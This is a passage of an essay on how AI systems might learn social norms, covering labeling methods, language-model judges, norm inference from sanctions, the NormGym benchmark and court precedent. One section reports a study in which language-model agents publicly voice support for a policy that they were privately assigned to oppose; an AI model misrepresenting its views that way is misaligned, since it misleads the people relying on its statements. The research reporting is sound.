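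Another possible explanation is that judging a violation is a different mental task from listing facts. People consider what a rule is for as well as what it literally forbids, and *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that both also influence language models' verdicts. A sleepy greyhound is large, but it may not be the kind of dog the ban was meant to keep out. A labeler who only answers questions about its size, coat and temper cannot record that judgment.

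These explanations imply different remedies. If people are responding to the consequences of a wrong verdict, a developer could ask them how sure they are about the facts and apply a stricter threshold. If they are thinking about the rule's purpose, no threshold will help, because the factual answers don't reflect that purpose. Varying the penalty would help to distinguish the two, since the first explanation predicts a larger gap when the owner faces eviction than when she faces a polite reminder. Balagopalan and colleagues didn't try this. They found no significant change when they asked whether an item complied with the code instead of whether it violated it, or when people assessed the features before giving their verdict.

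A normative label shows how people apply a rule they were given, and they may not endorse the rule themselves. A labeler who thinks a ban on short shorts is silly may answer "no violation" to express disagreement with the ban, while another who also disagrees with it may apply it strictly.

Asking labelers about a decision and its consequences is one way to make the possible harms explicit. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, a 2026 audit of the filters that screen training text, two annotators said whether they would remove each of 500 sentences. They could also describe the harm that keeping or removing it might cause. They agreed on 85% of the sentences. Because nobody labeled the same sentences for toxicity alone, the audit can't show how much the question changed the answers.

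### Personal opinions and written guidelines

The word "descriptive" has another meaning in work on labeling. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call annotation descriptive if it invites labelers to give their own opinions, and prescriptive if they must apply a standard written by the dataset's creators. They gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people. In the table, κ measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement.

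| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Telling people to apply criteria achieved little unless the criteria were detailed. But the high agreement in the second group shows only that the labelers could follow the guidelines. Their labels are evidence of what the people who wrote the guidelines endorse, while the first group's answers are evidence of what 20 individuals think.

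Balagopalan and colleagues class both of these paradigms as descriptive in their own sense, because labelers in both judge what a post is like, not whether it breaks a policy. The distinction is less clear for the second group, because checking a post against detailed criteria for hate speech is very close to applying a rule, although the question doesn't imply any consequence for the person who wrote the post.

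Layout can affect labels even when the definitions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech in one of five layouts. People called 51.6% of the tweets offensive when both questions were on one screen, but 59.0% when they labeled all their tweets for offensive language before going through them again for hate speech. The hate speech figures ranged from 26.8% to 33.5%. These differences are about as large as the gaps Balagopalan and colleagues found for clothing and comments. Balagopalan and colleagues also used different screens for their two procedures, so layout might explain part of those gaps, though it is less likely to explain the larger gaps they found.

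Kern and colleagues found that models did no better when tested on labels collected with the same layout as their training data, but Balagopalan and colleagues found that models did clearly better when labelers had been asked the same question for the training and test data.

### Language models as labelers

There seems to be no published replication of the four-code experiment with new human labelers. The closest recent parallel uses language models as judges. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six models 500 conversations between users and AI systems and 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published specification for its models. The judges assessed each conversation against one rule at a time, and separately against the whole set. Depending on the judge, verdicts changed significantly for 65 to 79% of the rules,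 almost always becoming more lenient when the judge saw the whole set. In one conversation, an AI system told a parent to try melatonin for a 10-year-old for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it saw that rule alone, but found no violation when it saw all 57.

As with the human labelers, splitting the question into parts produced more judgments of violation. But the question in both of these procedures is about rule-breaking, so the result isn't another example of the gap between facts and norms. Checking many rules separately also creates more chances for error. If each check had a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, 57 checks would produce at least one about 44% of the time. The overall verdicts conflicted in roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. Accumulated errors could explain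 some of that conflict, but they can't explain why verdicts on individual rules changed.

Liao and colleagues trained one judge to make its verdict on the whole set match its separate verdicts, which reduced the share of conversations with a conflict from 71% to 38%. They note that training in the opposite direction would have been equally valid. Someone therefore has to choose between the stricter and the more lenient reading of the rules, since either could make the judge consistent.

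A model asked a direct question may not be as lenient as people are. In *PROBE* (2026), two researchers and a language model judged whether AI agents had complied with four policies. On the 207 cases where the researchers agreed, they found violations in 20% and the model found them in 77%. The model flagged 121 cases that the researchers had judged compliant and missed four of the violations they found. More detailed instructions may help. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), they brought models' rates of flagging posts closer to those of human annotators. But wording can change verdicts even when the policy's meaning stays the same. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), equivalent rewrites of a policy reversed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the changes that occurred when a judge repeated the task.

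Developers can't predict these effects by testing the questions on people. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the tweets from the layout experiment. Asking about offensive language and hate speech together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 points but raised the share that the models called offensive by 2.7 points.

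Older models showed a gap in the opposite direction from the human one. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, gave three models frames from 928 home surveillance videos, 39% of which contained a theft or break-in according to human annotators. Gemini 1.0 never answered yes when asked whether a crime was happening, and Claude 3 Sonnet answered yes 12% of the time. Each answered yes in about 45% of cases when asked whether the police should be called. The comparison with the four codes is loose, since a person can have good reason to call the police without being sure of a crime. These questions also differ from the paired "will" and "should" questions that researchers use to test whether a model separates prediction from approval.

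### Past decisions or new judgments

One objection to direct verdicts is that a labeler who dislikes a group may find more violations in what its members wear or write. A checklist of facts seems to leave less room for such prejudice. Balagopalan and colleagues reply that the gap was largest for meals and dogs, where prejudice against protected groups is unlikely to matter much. They add that factual records can be biased too. COMPAS, a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, learned from records of who was arrested again, which also reflect whom the police choose to arrest.

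The first reply shows that prejudice isn't needed to explain the gap, but it doesn't rule out that prejudice affects direct verdicts when labelers hold it. Leniency can be unfair if labelers extend it to some people more readily than to others, and photographs of food can't reveal that.

Groups also disagree about what to do given the same facts. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, analyzed the judgments of 16,221 Americans on 102,463 online comments. Women wanted a comment removed with probability 0.33, compared with 0.30 for men, although women didn't perceive more toxicity. In simulations, moderation reduced the toxicity that women perceived by 22.5% when 10% of moderators were men, but by 12% when 90% were. Labels for toxicity alone would miss this disagreement about removal, but if labelers are asked directly whether to remove a comment, the result depends on who they are.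 Even a moderator pool that matched the US population left Black and LGB users with the least protection.

Balagopalan and colleagues propose improving how people reach the judgments. Developers would collect new decisions under conditions designed to limit bias, instead of training a system on decisions an institution has already made. For example, they could remove the names and photographs from old disciplinary cases and ask people to decide them again. This costs more than using an archive, but the extra cost is modest for simple rules. The four-code study paid labelers roughly a dollar per item for each procedure. Asking qualified people to read whole case files would be far more expensive.

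New judgments have their own weaknesses. A past decision usually had real consequences, and the person who made it may have heard evidence that no summary contains. A paid labeler risks nothing by being careless, and she may answer differently later. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) collected judgments about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Models trained on different sessions with the same participants made significantly different predictions. A later study of kidney allocation, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), repeated six cases within sessions and across up to five sessions. This helps separate carelessness from a change of mind, because someone who contradicts herself within a single session has probably not reconsidered her values.

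The choice also depends on what kind of endorsement the system should learn. On the official-acts account, a school's past rulings show how it applies its dress code, and strangers' opinions can't replace them, however many are collected. If the aim is a code that students, parents and teachers could all accept, past rulings are weaker evidence because they may record only what the principal thought. New judgments would then be more useful, if they come from the people who have to live under the code and the researchers also ask whether the code should exist.

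## Inferring approval from other people's reactions

Collecting new judgments costs money, but people also judge each other's conduct without being asked, and some records preserve their reactions. Suppose passengers in the quiet carriage of a train often take phone calls. If other passengers sometimes tell them to stop, or callers apologize when they notice someone staring, calls are probably against the norm there, even though they are common.

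### How a few complaints can outweigh many calls

A learner can treat this as a choice between two hypotheses: calls are allowed, or they are forbidden but frequent. Both predict plenty of calls, so the number of calls doesn't favor either. Complaints can. Let a be the probability that a call draws a complaint if calls are allowed, and f the probability if they are forbidden. After n calls, k of which drew complaints, Bayes' rule gives

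odds that calls are forbidden = prior odds × (f/a)^k × ((1 − f)/(1 − a))^(n − k)

Suppose passengers complain about 5% of calls if calls are forbidden and, because anyone can be in a bad mood, 0.1% if they are allowed. Each complaint multiplies the odds that calls are forbidden by 50, and each call without one multiplies them by about 0.95, so about 78 calls without a complaint cancel one complaint. The table uses invented rates and starts from even odds.

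| Complaint rate if forbidden | Complaint rate if allowed | Complaints in 100 calls | Odds that calls are forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 3 | 950 to 1 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 0 | 1 to 150 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 3 | 7 to 1 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.9 to 1 |

In the first row, nobody complained about 97 of the callers, yet the learner is still almost certain that the norm exists. In the last row, passengers rarely enforce the norm, so a hundred calls without a complaint barely change the learner's belief.

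The learner needs a source for the two rates. Because complaints are also behavior, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to them, so the learner must assume that people mostly complain about what they disapprove of.

The formula also treats each complaint as independent evidence. If the second and third passengers complained only because they had heard the first, and would have done so under either hypothesis, the odds in the first row drop from 950:1 to about 0.4:1. Such copying is plausible. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* cites earlier work in which people changed how they punished unfairness after observing someone else's preference.

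The same formula applies to the caller's own reactions, with separate rates. An apology is especially useful because it suggests that the person who broke the rule accepts it. The visitors who mailed stolen wood back to Petrified Forest also accepted the rule they had broken. An excuse ("my mother is in the hospital") implies that the call needed one. Concealment is weaker evidence because people also hide birthday presents and bank passwords, and nobody thinks that is wrong.

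### Votes and verdicts in online communities

Members of online communities vote on each other's comments, which leaves a very large record of mild approval and disapproval. In *VALUESCOPE*, Park, Li and colleagues (2024) used votes from 13 Reddit communities to estimate how each one receives different styles of comment. This is hard to see from raw votes because there are few like-for-like comparisons. For example, comments in r/askscience, where people answer science questions, are mostly serious, while those in its parody, r/shittyaskscience, are mostly sarcastic.

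The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite comments in five versions with the same content, ranging, for example, from very toxic to very supportive. Another model, trained on the community's real votes, predicted each version's score. In their illustration, changing "ty!" to "thank you" raises the predicted score from 2 to 5, which they attribute to formality.

The r/askscience community strongly favored serious and supportive comments, which fits its rule against jokes. In the politics communities, predicted approval fell steeply as comments became more casual. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model how common each style is, so finding common but unwelcome styles would require a separate count. The voting model picked the higher-scoring of two real comments only 73.9% of the time, and nobody voted on the rewritten comments. An upvote may also show enjoyment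 rather than approval, as may a Twitter user's wish to see more of a tweet.

*SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) is an earlier dataset that contains explicit verdicts. It has 32,766 anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did, or might do, and ask whether they are in the wrong, along with 626,714 verdicts from other members. In a sample of 2,500 anecdotes, 54.4% of the verdicts blamed the other person, 29.8% blamed the person who posted, 8.9% blamed nobody and 4.8% blamed everybody. The rest were requests for more information.

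One forum poster told a door-to-door salesperson "Sorry, not interested" and shut the door. A friend thought this was rude, but all seven forum members who gave a verdict blamed the salesperson. A learner given only the friend's reaction would have got the community's view wrong.

Members often disagree, which limits how well their verdicts can be predicted. Lourie and colleagues estimated that a predictor given the exact share of the community holding each view would score 0.71, on a scale where 1 is perfect and rare verdicts count as much as common ones. The best language model they tested scored about 0.31. When the task was to pick the less ethical of two briefly described actions, the best model scored 0.78 and people scored 0.80, so much of the difficulty probably lay in following the longer stories.

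The anecdotes are an unrepresentative sample of conduct, because people post when they are unsure or have been criticized. They also tell their own side, which may partly explain why the verdicts favor them.

### Learning rules from statements and from conduct

Writers sometimes state outright whether people do something or whether they should. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, built a system that stores the two separately, so that neither entry changes the other. The system uses "People sometimes steal" to record how common stealing is, and "You should not steal" to record that stealing is impermissible.

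The system assigns 0.9 of its belief to what each sentence says and leaves 0.1 uncommitted, because speakers can be wrong. If one person says that you can eat on the bus and another says that you should not, the system's rule for combining evidence gives each view about 0.47 and leaves about 0.05 uncommitted. After reading 100 such sentences, the system answered all 94 test questions correctly, and it mistook only 4 of 135 other sentences for statements of a norm. But the questions covered only what the system had read. The researchers had also written or simplified the sentences, which made them clearer than what people usually say when they react to a phone call on a train.

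In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) tried to learn rules from the behavior of several agents, without statements or sanctions. In their simulated world, agents eat apples, clean a river and have their own territories. A newcomer knows that the others want apples. When one of them passes up apples on another agent's land, the newcomer assigns a higher probability to a rule against taking them. It updates the probability of each of 68 candidate rules based on how probable the observed actions would be if that rule held.

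With three experienced agents following five rules, the newcomer had found 83% of the rules after 300 steps, on average, but only 32% of the rules it believed in were real. For example, it concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% polluted. It had never seen anyone do so, but only because the others cleaned the river before it got that dirty. The newcomer also gave a probability of only 0.4 to a real rule that farmers must pay their cleaners, apparently because farmers often failed to catch up with the cleaner in time. Seeing an unpaid cleaner get angry would have given it evidence for that rule.

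The newcomer also assumes that people rarely break the rules they share, so the method is a poor fit for norms that people often break, where reactions matter most. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that later work add sanctions, since a sanction is both evidence that a norm exists and a reason to obey it.

### Hidden norms in NormGym

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, tested whether AI agents can learn a norm from conduct and sanctions together. A newcomer enters a simulated café, drawn as a grid, where a group of other agents is already going about its business. One hidden norm applies to everybody. The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, so that a model cannot know them from its training. They cover:

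- access, such as which door to leave by (12 norms)
- procedure, such as moving only on even-numbered turns (11)
- coordination, through the shape of the line at the counter (16)
- allocation, such as which group sits where (11)

Agents can break the norm, but when one does, it is marked with a red X that everyone can see. At least one agent in the café ignores the norm, so the newcomer can observe violations.

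The newcomer runs errands for 200 steps and keeps updating a written statement of what it thinks the norm is. It then takes its final statement into six new episodes, three in the café and three in another building. The researchers designed all six episodes so that the shortest route breaks the norm. An episode counts as a success only if the newcomer finishes its errands without breaking the norm.

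| Model | Success in the café | Success in another building | Errands completed in the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.3% | 4.0% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.3% | 0.6% | 38.3% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0% | 0% | 3.0% |

When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success in the café rose to 90.7%, so its main difficulty was working out the norm. People reached 88%, but that figure uses only the best performance on each of 25 norms. It is evidence that people can solve the tasks, but it doesn't measure how well a typical person does.

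Li and colleagues also compared the models' statements about the norm with their behavior. In the stronger models, the stated beliefs became more accurate over the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, although the models kept breaking the norm and receiving sanctions. Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate, even though 43% of the separate rules in its final statements were spurious additions and another 29% repeated its task instructions. In one case, it described the correct line at the counter but added an exit route and some no-go areas that were not part of the norm. GPT-5.6 Sol graded all the statements, including its own. Human raters agreed with about 70% of a sample of its grades, so small differences between models may not be meaningful.

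The models learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations and almost nothing from watching agents comply. This is a failure because every violation in NormGym draws a sanction and nothing else does (f is 1 and a is 0 in the formula), so one unpunished breach rules out a suspected norm. GPT-5.6 Sol mistakenly inferred that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It then observed 173 moves that broke this rule without penalty, but dropped the rule only after receiving a penalty itself.

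It was better at not mistaking habits for norms. The researchers took eight norms it had mastered and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every step, which never drew a sanction. It still succeeded every time on six of the eight norms.

Training helped only a little. The best of four kinds of training raised a small model's success rate on unfamiliar norms from zero to 13.7%, but the model still learned almost nothing from how others behaved.

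### Punishers with motives of their own

Sanctions in NormGym depend only on the norm, but a human punisher may have other motives. Suppose a train inspector keeps a share of every fine. He fines 5% of calls if they are forbidden and 4% even if they are allowed. Three fines in 100 calls then leave the odds that calls are forbidden at about 0.7 to 1, whereas three complaints from ordinary passengers had raised them to 950 to 1.

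People make a similar adjustment for a punisher's motives. In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) told participants about invented acts such as "daxing" and how an authority responded. Punishment made an act seem considerably more wrong when the authority was described as caring about justice, and the effect was a little over half as large when the authority was described as not caring particularly. Participants also tended to learn more from punishment by the offender's ally, who had a reason to be lenient, than from punishment by a competitor.

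A learner can copy this approach by inferring the punisher's motives and the norm together, but the result depends on its prior beliefs. In another experiment, one group initially believed that daxing was harmful and another that it was harmless. Both then read about the same four harsh punishments. Afterwards they were still about 2 points apart on a seven-point scale of wrongness, and they had come to disagree about whether the authority was just. In the researchers' model, both groups reason correctly from their starting points.

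A larger archive of punishments may not show which norms people hold. Radkani and colleagues mention the universities that suspended student protesters in the spring of 2024. Some observers concluded that the protests had violated campus norms, while others concluded that the university leaders were biased. A system trained on the disciplinary files would need some estimate of how biased the leaders were before it could learn a norm from the suspensions.

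### Norms that few people privately support

Even impartial punishers can enforce a norm that hardly anyone believes in. This can happen under pluralistic ignorance, where most people privately reject a norm but each assumes the others accept it. *Coevolutionary Dynamics of Actions and Opinions in Social Networks* (2022) describes a campus where most students privately opposed heavy drinking, thought their peers favored it, and drank more than they were comfortable with. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott found that men in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did, according to a summary in *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026), a paper about search systems.

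*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result without any false beliefs about what others want. Its agents learn to predict what the group punishes and get a reward for punishing the same things. In one game, berries grow best if everybody plants the same color. Half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green, yet some groups settled on blue because early random behavior favored it. An observer could correctly infer that these groups enforce planting blue, but would be wrong to infer that anyone likes blue best.

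Private disagreement also goes unspoken in groups of language models. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) ran 100 policy discussions with 20 agents each and assigned 16 of the agents a private belief that the policy was bad. Depending on the model, an average of 64% to 94% of these opponents said nothing against the policy in public. One agent then openly dissented and asked whether anyone else felt the same. For seven of the eight models, opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in at most 26% of the discussions.

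The setup encouraged this result because YS told the opponents that they wanted to fit in and that other people seemed to support the policy. When YS removed both instructions, 52% to 92% still conformed, but the scoring counts a neutral remark as conforming. The experiment shows how badly a public transcript can misrepresent private views, but not how often this happens in human groups.

Reactions in such groups are good evidence of which norm is in force but poor evidence of what people endorse, on Frankfurt's or Watson's account. To find out what people endorse, a learner has to ask them in private, and they have to trust that their answers will stay private. Private answers can also show how fragile a norm is. In studies YS cites, people changed their behavior quickly once they learned what others really thought.

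### When silence means little

Vinitsky and colleagues count every unused opportunity to punish as approval. In their driving example, each moment that a driver within earshot doesn't honk is an "approval event". This can work in a simulation, but a real driver may stay silent because they were looking the other way or are afraid of the other driver.

Olson and Forbus discuss a more cautious treatment, which their system does not yet use. Suppose a child at a steakhouse sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor, and no one reacts. The first child could commit 0.9 of her belief to "obligatory or optional" without guessing which of the two applies. But this leaves at most 0.1 for "forbidden", so it still treats silence as strong evidence of permission. If the other diners were too polite to scold a stranger's child, she should leave most of her belief uncommitted.

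A learner can judge how strongly silence suggests approval by checking whether the same people object to other things. If passengers in the quiet carriage regularly ask people to turn down their music but never mention phone calls, they probably don't mind the calls. If they never object to anything, their silence is almost no evidence of approval. The comparison has to be between offenders of similar standing, because an employee who scolds a colleague for being late may say nothing when a manager is late.

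People also stay silent when everybody obeys a norm, because there is nothing to punish. Vinitsky and colleagues found that their agents did worse in the long run if they kept updating their predictions of what the group punishes. One possible reason is that the punished behavior had become rare, so the agents forgot that it was forbidden and started doing it again. A learner should therefore remember past sanctions, and should not take later silence as a sign that the group has changed its view unless somebody has announced the change, as a court does when it overrules a precedent.

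## How courts overrule precedent

Courts announce changes of view in public, with a date, a vote and written reasons. The US Supreme Court rarely overrules itself. In *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?*, the Pew Research Center counted 236 rulings that overturned an earlier one among the 29,202 the Court issued up to its 2024 term. What such a ruling shows about what the Court endorses depends on which part of the old decision it gave up and why.

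### Which parts of a decision bind

A decision contains a judgment, which settles the dispute between the parties, and usually an opinion that explains it. The holding, which is the rule the judges needed to reach their result, binds later courts. Any other statement in the opinion, such as a comment on a situation that hasn't arisen, is a dictum (plural dicta). Later judges may find a dictum persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

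Judges often disagree about where a holding ends. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that President Wilson could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent, even though a statute required it. Chief Justice Taft wrote more broadly that the President could remove executive officers in general. President Roosevelt later fired a member of the Federal Trade Commission without giving any of the reasons allowed by the commission's statute. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court ruled against Roosevelt, accepting *Myers* only on the narrow point about postmasters and disapproving Taft's broader statements. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six justices went back to those statements, while three dissenters defended the narrow reading. Although Taft's opinion hasn't changed, a system that extracted the general rule from it would have had the law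 wrong in 1940 and would have it right today.

### Following, distinguishing, narrowing and overruling

A court follows a precedent by applying its holding to a similar case. It distinguishes a precedent by finding a relevant difference between the cases, which leaves the holding intact. It narrows a precedent by reading the holding to cover fewer cases than it once seemed to. It overrules a precedent by declaring that it is no longer law.

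The Court did all of these in its cases about presidential firings. In *Humphrey's* (1935), it distinguished *Myers* because FTC commissioners, unlike postmasters, did "quasi-judicial" and "quasi-legislative" work in aid of the courts and Congress. In 1958 it followed *Humphrey's* in a case about a body that handled compensation claims from the Second World War. In 2010 and 2020 it read *Humphrey's* narrowly and refused to extend it to new kinds of job protection. President Trump later fired two FTC commissioners because their service was inconsistent with his priorities, and in June 2026 the Court overruled *Humphrey's*. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the Court, thought little of the precedent was left by then, so he made the overruling conditional: "If anything more is left of *Humphrey's*, we overrule it."

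Courts often weaken a precedent without overruling it. According to KVIA, a Texas news station, the political scientist Lee Epstein studied 558 cases from 2005 to 2013 in which advocates had targeted an earlier decision. The Supreme Court explicitly overturned a precedent in 4% of them and departed from one in about 28%. Deciding which cases belong on a list of overruled decisions also takes judgment. The Constitution Annotated's *Supreme Court Decisions Overruled by Subsequent Decision* (2014) warns that readers must deduce some overrulings from the principles of related cases, and that opinions about these will differ.

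### Who may overrule whom

Only the court that set a precedent, or a court above it, can overrule it. In the United States, lower courts must follow a Supreme Court precedent that directly applies, even when they have good reason to think the Court has changed its mind. In *Rodriguez de Quijas v. Shearson/American Express* (1989), a court of appeals had refused to follow a 1953 Supreme Court decision because later cases had made it look obsolete. The Supreme Court agreed that the old decision was wrong and overruled it, but rebuked the lower court for not leaving that step to the Supreme Court.

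A lower court can therefore apply a rule that its judges doubt. The Sixth Circuit's *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2024) concerned limits on what political parties may spend on advertising in consultation with their own candidates. The Supreme Court had upheld those limits in 2001, in *Colorado II*, but the challengers argued that the Court's later decisions had undercut its reasoning. Chief Judge Sutton, writing for ten of the sixteen judges, agreed that the cases were in tension but upheld the limits because the Supreme Court had never overruled *Colorado II*. The Supreme Court overruled it on June 30, 2026, in a decision also titled *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission*, where Justice Kavanaugh praised the "insightful opinions" in which most of the Sixth Circuit's judges had questioned the precedent. A learner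 that counted the 2024 ruling as ten judges' endorsement of the 2001 rule would have misread it.

The Supreme Court can overrule itself, though it values settled law for its own sake. Justice Brandeis wrote in 1932 that in most matters it is more important for a rule to be settled than to be settled right, according to the National Constitution Center's *A short list of overturned Supreme Court landmark decisions*. Constitutional cases differ because legislators can correct a misread statute but can rarely amend the Constitution.

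From 1898, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, treated its own past decisions as binding, so only Parliament could correct its mistakes. In the Practice Statement of 1966, the judges announced that they would still normally follow those decisions but would depart from one when it appeared right to do so. They promised to bear in mind the danger of upsetting contracts, property settlements and tax arrangements, and the special need for certainty in criminal law. The statement did not change how lower courts used precedent. Before 1966, a judge in the Lords might follow a precedent simply because he had no choice, so a learner should treat a ruling that did so as weaker evidence of what he endorsed than a similar ruling made later.

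### The reasons justices weigh

Stare decisis is the policy of standing by past decisions. When US Supreme Court justices consider overruling a decision, they usually ask whether it was well reasoned, whether it fits with related decisions and whether courts can apply it predictably. They also look at later changes in law or fact, and at who has relied on the decision. The Congressional Research Service finds overruling hard to predict, partly because the Court has not given a complete list of factors or said how much weight each one carries.

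*Slaughter* and three other recent cases show how the justices use these factors. *Janus v. American Federation of State, County, and Municipal Employees* (2018) concerned the fees that Illinois made public employees pay to unions they hadn't joined. *Abood v. Detroit Board of Education* (1977) had allowed such fees for the costs of bargaining, but not for a union's politics. In *Janus*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that charging for either purpose violated freedom of speech. In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the Court held that a jury must be unanimous to convict someone of a serious crime, and rejected *Apodaca v. Oregon* (1972), which had let states accept a vote of ten to two. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), it upheld a Mississippi ban on most abortions after 15 weeks and overruled *Roe v. Wade* (1973) and *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), which had protected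 a right to abortion.

The majorities began with the quality of the old reasoning. *Apodaca* was the easiest to criticize, and nobody on the Court in 2020 defended it as correct. Four justices in 1972 thought the Constitution never required unanimous juries, and four thought it always did. Justice Powell alone thought it required them in federal trials but not in state ones. His vote upheld the convictions, although all eight of his colleagues rejected his theory. In a part of the *Ramos* opinion that only Justices Ginsburg and Breyer joined, Justice Gorsuch argued that *Apodaca* had bound only the parties to it, because a decision governs later cases through its reasoning and no majority had agreed on any.

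The other old decisions did have defenders. Justice Alito wrote in *Dobbs* that *Roe* was egregiously wrong from the start, because the Constitution doesn't mention abortion and no such right was deeply rooted in the nation's history. The dissenters answered that the Constitution protects liberty in general terms and its meaning isn't limited to what people in 1868 would have recognized. Better historical research could settle some details of this dispute, but not how much authority the history should have.

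Workability concerns whether judges can apply a rule with similar results. In *Janus*, the majority complained that nobody could draw a clear line between bargaining and politics. Justice Kagan replied in dissent that the Court had heard only a handful of cases about the line in forty years. In *Dobbs*, the majority made much the same complaint about *Casey*'s ban on laws that place an "undue burden" on women seeking abortions, and the dissenters pointed out that constitutional law is full of general standards. Roberts listed competing readings of *Humphrey's*: it might protect all agencies led by several members, only those balanced between the parties, only those with a little executive power, or only those that resembled the FTC of 1935. But the lower-court opinions he cited for these readings all date from 2024 and 2025. By then the Supreme Court had narrowed the precedent without saying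 exactly what was left, so it probably caused some of the confusion itself.

In *Janus*, Kagan had made a similar complaint about consistency. The majority cited recent decisions that criticized *Abood*, and she replied that the same justices had written the criticism. A court can make any precedent look out of place by criticizing it for a few years first. In *Slaughter*, the two sides disagreed about which case was the outlier. Roberts thought *Humphrey's* conflicted with almost every later case, while Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, thought *Myers* had been the neglected one until the Court revived it a few years earlier.

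Later events can matter too. When the Court overruled *Colorado II*, Kavanaugh noted that political action committees had raised over $15.7 billion in the 2024 election cycle and parties only $2.7 billion, so the earlier worry about parties being too powerful looked out of date. In *Janus*, the majority pointed to the growing cost of public workforces, according to OnLabor's *Janus v. AFSCME*, and treated bargaining over it as more political than it had been in the 1970s. The *Dobbs* dissenters objected that neither law nor fact had changed in a way that undermined *Roe*. The majority thought no such change was necessary if a decision had been wrong from the start, and gave the example of *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), which had allowed racial segregation.

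### Why reliance is a different kind of reason

Reliance on a decision counts in favor of keeping it, whether or not it was right. The Congressional Research Service divides reliance into economic, societal and government reliance, and the four cases include all three.

| Overruling | Precedent and its age | Vote | Reliance that the dissenters stressed | Majority's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Janus* | *Abood*, 41 years | 5–4 | Thousands of contracts covering millions of employees | Contracts are short, and unions knew that *Abood* was in doubt |
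| *Ramos* | *Apodaca*, 48 years | 6–3 | Convictions in two states that relied on the old rule | The states might have to retry some hundreds of cases |
| *Dobbs* | *Roe*, 49 years | 5–4 on overruling | Women had planned their lives around access to abortion | Reliance of this kind is too intangible for courts to assess |
| *Slaughter* | *Humphrey's*, 91 years | 6–3 | Congress had created dozens of independent agencies | Congress cannot gain a power by relying on a mistake |

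According to Justia's *Janus v. State, County, and Municipal Employees* (2018), the majority discounted unions' reliance on *Abood* partly because the unions had known for years about its "uncertain status." This argument is weaker than it looks. If judges can discount reliance on a precedent because they have already expressed doubts about it, they can remove an obstacle to overruling it by announcing that they might. The majority's point about short contracts is stronger, since most unions would have had to renegotiate soon anyway.

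Justice Alito, dissenting in *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), accused the majority of showing little regard for "enormous reliance". Gorsuch replied that nobody had married, bought a house or opened a business expecting that a court could convict someone on a jury vote of ten to two. Retrials are expensive, but the Court had imposed comparable costs before when it changed criminal procedure.

*Slaughter* has the most direct evidence of reliance. Within weeks of the 1935 decision, the House of Representatives amended its bill to create the National Labor Relations Board to embody the ruling. Sotomayor added that businesses and ordinary people had also planned on the assumption that experts would make some government decisions without partisan pressure. Roberts answered that one branch of government may not acquire another's power by adverse possession, the legal doctrine under which someone who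 occupies land for long enough can come to own it. This is a fair reply about Congress, but it hardly applies to businesses. His reply about businesses was that the public relies on a Constitution that makes the President accountable, which assumes that he was right about what the Constitution requires. Sotomayor's objection seems correct, because a doctrine meant to protect reliance on mistaken decisions cannot do so if judges ignore that reliance once they have found the mistake. *A President Unbound*, a 2026 essay in the *California Law Review Online*, likewise finds that the Court gave stare decisis little if any weight.

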